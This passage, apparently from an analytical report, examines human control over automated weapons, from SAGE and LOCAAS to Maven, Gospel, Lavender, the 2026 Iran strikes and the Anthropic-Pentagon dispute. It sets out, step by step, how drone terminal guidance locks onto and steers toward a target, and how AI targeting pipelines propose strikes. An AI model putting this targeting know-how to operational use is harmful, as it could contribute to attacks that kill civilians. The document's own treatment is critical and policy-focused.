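- trucks in 62 square miles = 62 × 5 = 310
- chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.999³¹⁰ ≈ 27 per cent
- chance with four times the area = 1 − 0.999¹²⁴⁰ ≈ 71 per cent

These figures are invented, but the effect is general. A weapon that identifies each truck correctly 99.9 per cent of the time becomes dangerous when it passes enough of them. CAPTOR avoided this problem because its targets were submarines, which civilians don't travel in. A data link to a human operator would have reduced the risk for LOCAAS, but it would have cost more and an enemy could have jammed it.

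LOCAAS is good evidence that American officials have refused a working weapon out of concern about whom it might kill. The history of SAGE offers no evidence as clear, because the Air Force resisted or dropped automation there mainly over delay and cost. But rejecting LOCAAS was a single decision by one group of officials, and the Directive would let their successors decide differently. The ICRC reports that militaries are now widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons, including "offensive" weapons that loiter over an area looking for something to attack.

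*Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military website Grounded Curiosity, rejects Work's central principle. It argues that human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, and that autonomous systems may have to run at human speed so that people can exercise that control. This rule would be reasonable for a weapon that hunts trucks, where a minute's delay usually does little harm, but it would have made Safeguard useless, because Safeguard's computer had to act faster than people could. Limits on targets, area and duration are more practical for missile defences than a demand for slower machines.

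### Whether air defence lowered the standard

Bode and Watts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of system. They argue that decades of automated air defence have made a reduced human role seem normal, though no one openly decided that it should be. They call this an emerging norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Norms can grow out of practice, so if crews supervise automatic systems for long enough, militaries come to regard supervision as sufficient control. Diplomats who try to write a stricter rule then find the weaker one already in use.

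Their evidence is their catalogue of air defences and a close study of four that shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. At least 89 militaries operate air defences with some automatic functions. Across the catalogue, the researchers find the operator's job changing from active control to passive supervision, a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". Specialists in human-machine interaction have known about this problem for years. Militaries responded by changing tactics and training, but did not ask whether they should keep adding automation.

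The Directive supports Bode and Watts's argument more strongly than their word "unspoken" suggests, because its exemption for supervised defences of bases and ships puts the lower standard in writing. Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for the same class of weapon, and the ICRC would restrict such defences but not ban them. Even people who want much stricter rules have accepted that a person need only supervise when the target is a missile. By contrast, SAGE's designers assumed in 1957 that an officer would commit each weapon.

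It is harder to show that habit rather than necessity produced the change. Missiles became too fast for people to approve each shot, so any country facing them had to choose between automatic defence and no defence. If necessity is the whole explanation, the lower standard should stay limited to fast incoming weapons, as it is in the Directive's exemption. If Bode and Watts are right, it should spread to slower targets, where people have time to decide. The trends the ICRC describes are consistent with such a spread, but cheaper drones and better software could have caused it without any precedent from air defence.

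Bode and Watts's choice of cases is another weakness. All four are failures, so they cannot show how often a supervising operator has stopped a machine from making a mistake. In at least two, people gave the order to fire. The captain of *Vincennes* did so in 1988, and in January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran after failing to reach their superiors. Bode and Watts can reply that automation had shaped what those people knew and how long they had to decide. The display problems on *Vincennes* probably did have that effect. But in 1983 Soviet officers gave orders by voice to a pilot who could see the Korean airliner's windows, and he shot it down, so people with little automation can make the same error.

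Bode and Watts want Patriot's operators to understand the system and be able to question its choices. They want new international law to require both, along with enough knowledge of the situation and the power to stop an attack. A SAGE controller probably understood the situation better than he understood the system, since he could ask the pilot what he saw but had little access to the rules in the program. By this standard, human control in SAGE was already incomplete in 1958, even though a person chose every target. It is therefore doubtful that air defence once met the full standard and later fell below it.

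### The UN decision of November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons such as blinding lasers. In practice its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. In 2023 they instructed their expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or something weaker.

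Pressure for a binding treaty grew during 2026. In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated an earlier joint call for binding rules, saying the fundamental concerns had not changed "but the risks have intensified" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The chair of the meeting that received the report praised the result, while Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down".

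The members then met in Geneva for a week in November. Halfway through, the campaign coalition behind Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, follows the wording through the last days:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
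- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first and the second had gone.

The final decision, on 21 November, was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

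The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The decision is a small step forward from the task set in 2023, because the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But the members dropped the only wording on what it should contain. The ICRC has sought bans and restrictions since 2021, and any member can still keep them out. Three days later, in *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council, Spoljaric (2026) said that no weapon or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control.

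### What Washington and Beijing said

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

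The two governments had been more precise about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them, a commitment the White House published in its account of the meeting. Unlike "involved in military decisions", that wording specifies a particular decision and who must make it.

China's earlier proposals at the UN also suggest that the phrase may mean little for air defence. In a 2022 working paper, China listed the features of autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody can intervene during the whole process and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A system with an automatic mode and a hold-fire button has neither feature. A Safeguard officer who entered the release code and then watched the computer launch missiles would have been involved in a military decision, and so would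 the SAGE controller who aimed his light gun at each bomber.

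## AI in target selection and weapon guidance, 2017–2026

Militaries now use AI in two different parts of an engagement. A drone can steer itself onto a target that its pilot has picked, and software can search images and records for possible targets and propose them to an officer. News reports often call both "AI targeting". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against such broad labels because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. Self-steering drones raise much the same questions as SAGE's data link. Software that proposes targets does work that SAGE left to its surveillance and identification staff, and the officer who approves a strike may know little about the target beyond what the software shows.

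### Drones that finish an attack alone

Ukrainian and Russian forces attack each other with small, cheap drones that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a radio link, which often fails close to the target because the enemy jams it, or because hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance is software on the drone that completes the attack without the link. It generally works like this:

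1. The pilot flies to within a few hundred metres and marks the target on the video.
2. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like and searches each new frame for the closest match.
3. It measures how far the match is from the middle of the picture and turns the drone to reduce that distance.
4. It repeats this many times a second until impact, whether or not the pilot can still see the video.

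Suppose the picture is 640 pixels wide and the camera covers 90 degrees. A target 64 pixels to the right of the centre is arctan(64 ÷ 320), or about 11 degrees, to the right of the drone's heading. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. A truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 200 metres in that time, so the drone would miss if it kept its last heading.

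Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in 2025 that self-guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a crew would need on average fewer than two drones per hit, instead of five to ten. Crews probably used the software where it worked best, but even half that improvement would explain why armies are buying it.

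SAGE steered crewed interceptors such as the F-106 through the middle of an interception and left the end to the pilot. With a drone that guides itself for the last few seconds, the pilot finds the target and decides to attack it before the drone takes over. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack after that. The Bomarc missile is a closer precedent than the F-106 because its own radar took over in the dive.

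Jamming was a threat to SAGE's automatic steering, but in Ukraine it is the main reason for putting automatic steering on board.

The drone will attack the target the pilot chose only if the software can keep following that target. If smoke briefly hides a truck and the software then finds a better match in the truck next to it, the drone will attack a truck that nobody chose. The Air Force had the same worry about Bomarc's radar.

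Having the drone find its own target is a much larger step. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. According to Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish-language copy of the same article, every Ukrainian drone company its reporters spoke to leaves the final strike to a person because the risk to bystanders is too high. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so. The point about camouflage is more convincing because it concerns a weakness in their own products, but it would be less so if the software improved.

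### How Maven finds and passes on a target

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, partly because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, the software most people now call "Maven".

Defense One (2026) describes the staff work that Maven speeds up. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to the units.

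CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on public demonstrations and Palantir's own documents to explain how the software works. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the Army unit that developed it, the 18th Airborne Corps. Together they give this sequence:

1. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
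2. Computer-vision programs search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
5. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. A user orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

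SAGE already did the fourth step in 1958, showing officers which weapons were available and what they could do with them. The second step is newer, because SAGE's operators had to spot each aircraft themselves, while Maven searches first and directs the analyst's attention to what it finds.

Large language models also let an analyst question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

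Gains of that size do not necessarily mean people think less about each target. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same people could analyse about 33 times as many targets (1 ÷ 0.03) and give each one as much thought as before. This holds only if commanders keep the number of targets below that limit and do not also cut staff.

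According to Probasco, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people in exercises to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In 2024, Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, but Probasco does not report that anyone had met this goal. With 20 people, that rate would leave at most 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

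In an early exercise, the software found an inflatable tank in the open and passed its position to a Marine missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, and that the corps later cut it to less than one. Most of the time saved came from moving data between computers faster, which is safe to automate. The figures don't measure how long anyone considered whether the tank was a proper target.

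Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS describes dramatic improvement in the system since the early exercises, so these figures are probably out of date, but they still show why the analyst's check in the third step matters.

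That check can only remove false boxes, because an analyst who looks only where the software has drawn a box will not see what it missed. SAGE's operators had a similar blind spot under the painted-out parts of their radar screens.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used two systems in Gaza that propose different things. Gospel recommends mainly buildings, while Lavender rates individual people.

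Gospel combines surveillance data and recommends a structure to attack. An analyst examines the recommendation before the target goes to commanders for approval. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that during the war of May 2021 the machine produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them. He also said hundreds of people worked in the directorate that used it. Part of the increase must have come from the war, which gave the army more intelligence and more reason to look for targets.

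In early November 2023, about four weeks into the next war, the army said that the same directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets, or over 400 a day. It did not say how many came from Gospel. It described the aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. A match is reassuring only if the analyst reaches a conclusion separately, because an analyst who starts from the recommendation and looks for support will also produce matches.

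Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers whom he did not name. In their account, it worked as follows:

1. Engineers trained the program on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
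3. People above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak the list had 37,000 names.
4. An officer checked each name, often for about 20 seconds and mainly to confirm that the person was a man.
5. Another program sent an alert when the person entered his family home, where the air force could bomb him.

The officers said that the army had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same error rate held for the whole list of 37,000, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male would catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. One of the officers told Abraham that he had added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval.

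The army rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

The two accounts differ more over how officers used the software than over the software itself. A program that scores people can serve as a database if officers treat the score as one clue among several, or as a target list if they approve everyone who scores above a threshold. Abraham's six sources were anonymous, but they described their own work in detail. The army's reply describes what its rules required but gives neither an average time per check nor an error rate. The officers' account seems more informative about what happened in the first weeks of the war, though six people are too few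 to show how typical their experience was.

| | Maven | Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proposes | Objects in images, and weapons to strike them | Mainly buildings | People |
| Scale | 1,000 decisions an hour as a goal (Probasco) | 100 targets a day in 2021 (Kochavi) | 37,000 people in total (Abraham) |
| Staff | About 20 in an exercise (Probasco) | Hundreds in the directorate (Kochavi) | No figure given |
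| Time per approval | No figure given | No figure given | About 20 seconds (Abraham) |
| Accuracy | About 60 per cent in 2024 (Air Force Times) | No figure given | About 90 per cent in a sample (Abraham) |

The accuracy figures for Maven and Lavender are not comparable because they measure different tasks. Maven identifies objects in pictures, such as tanks, which an analyst can often recognise by looking again. Lavender's figure is for judging whether a person belongs to an armed group, which a picture cannot show.

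### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said planners used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) counts 5,500 strikes in 11 days, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports more than 13,000 targets by 9 April.

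The daily average fell from 1,000 targets on the first day to about 500 over the first 11 days and a little over 300 over the whole period, most likely because planners had prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this is the pace of the attacks and does not show how long anyone took to approve each target.

It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which was carried out without such software. The two comparisons may use different measures, but the tenfold figure needs more explanation than CSIS gives.

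DefenseScoop reported that Cooper said AI tools do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot". Defense One reported that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. That is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets, so the policy Defense One describes presumably covers planned strikes like these.

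The hours Cooper mentions may have gone mostly on collecting data, as they did for Cukor's analysts. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, therefore goes too far in citing his remarks as evidence that human deliberation had almost vanished. In one strike on the first day, however, people skipped a check they had time to make.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Klare, it killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Central Command officers had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated data, according to a New York Times report on the military's preliminary inquiry, summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026). A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also traced the strike to a probable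 error in the target list.

There was enough information to prevent the deadly school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public sources showed a school on the site and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who had only the old data would have had little reason to doubt the target. Finding the mistake required comparing new images with old ones, which image software does well, so the case partly supports more automation.

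The software may have flagged the problem. Three sources told CNN that alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Similarly, the crew of *Vincennes* had correct data on their consoles but acted on something else.

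Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI, and on the available evidence they are right about the immediate cause. But fast targeting software changes how much checking a staff has to do. If an analyst takes half an hour to verify an old target, a list of 1,000 takes 500 hours, or about 63 analysts for one working day. The Pentagon could easily have assigned that many before a war it had chosen to start, but doing so would have been much harder once the attacks were under way and commanders wanted new targets every day.

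Human Rights Watch argues that the findings show a violation of the laws of war, because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions and did not. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Pentagon began an independent investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike, but had not released the results by July (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress pressed for the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Press TV reported that American officials had known within hours that their own forces were responsible (*Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike*, 2026). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its account needs confirmation.

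### Whether people correct the machine

An officer's approval protects civilians only if the officer can tell good proposals from bad ones. Researchers have tested this ability with simplified military tasks. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest such experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

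People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that teaches officers what AI can do might therefore make them trust it more than they should. The participants were members of the public, though, and trained officers may behave differently.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues published a harsher test in 2024, with two experiments and more than 500 participants. People saw a quick series of aerial images with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which kind of symbol had gone with one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave a random opinion, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, people usually reversed their decision. Accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for their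 first answers to about 50 per cent for their final ones.

These participants had seen the evidence themselves and still deferred to a robot whose advice carried no information. The images had gone by quickly and left them unsure, so they had good reason to consider a second opinion, but they wrongly assumed that the robot's advice was worth something. An officer who receives a target from Lavender is in a similar position if nobody has told him how often the program is wrong.

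People can also trust a machine too little. In three experiments published by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in 2002, nearly 275 students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs, with help from either a person or an automated aid. They tended to rely on themselves, and they ignored the automated aid more often than the human one, even though they said they expected the automated aid to be better. In experiments published in 2003, students lost trust in a reliable aid after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

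Explanations therefore seem to make people rely on a machine more without making them better at judging when to do so. Having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's advice may help. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in a simulated court, with advice from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. People judged less accurately when they saw wrong advice before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. Maven's yellow box and Lavender's score both come before the human check, which is the worse order. But Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and then abandoned it, so changing the order cannot solve the problem completely.

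All these experiments used volunteers who had nothing at stake. Wood and colleagues list action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing, as a further risk in real operations. An officer whose superiors count approved targets has an incentive to approve them, unlike a student in a laboratory.

In computer security, people and software divide the work differently. Microsoft's Defender software, which protects office computers, can isolate a suspicious file automatically or wait for a security analyst to approve the action, depending on how the customer has set it. Staff can undo many of the automatic actions later. An organisation can let such software act first because a wrong decision usually leaves someone without a file for an hour. An officer who approves a bombing by mistake cannot reverse it, so the check has to work before the strike.

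### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude, one of the language models in Maven, became the subject of a legal dispute over who may set limits on military AI. The model, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and CSIS reports that it powered Maven's language functions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts both sides accept.

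Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, one on weapons and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the restricted weapons uses, given how serious a mistake could be, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws.

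Anthropic accepted weapons software that advises a person, but not software that attacks without a person involved. It was not trying to stop the Pentagon from using Claude to help choose targets that an officer then approved, and it said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

On 24 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from military work, or might use a law on essential production to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that they could not do without it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company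 a supply chain risk. American forces had meanwhile gone to war with Iran, reportedly using Claude through Maven.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The district court in California ruled on 27 August that the measures were "illegal and baseless". It found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

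The federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering the other law, had refused in April to suspend the designation. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

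The judges in the majority had worried at that hearing that the model was an unpredictable black box. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers made a similar point in California, calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not assess them as it does hardware. This argument also supports Anthropic's position on weapons, because if the Pentagon cannot predict what a model will do, it has little basis for letting that model attack people without supervision.

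This does not mean a company should decide. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may refuse the Pentagon's business but should not become part of its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight. Amodei accepted part of this argument, since he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

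A company's terms are a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic raised, and CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their models on classified networks. If one supplier refuses a use and its competitors allow it, the Pentagon can switch suppliers. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the only limits on autonomous weapons are the law and the Pentagon's own policy.

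On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

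Claude might not return to Maven even if Anthropic wins in court. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's products, MeriTalk reported. A government lawyer gave 30 September as the completion date, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.
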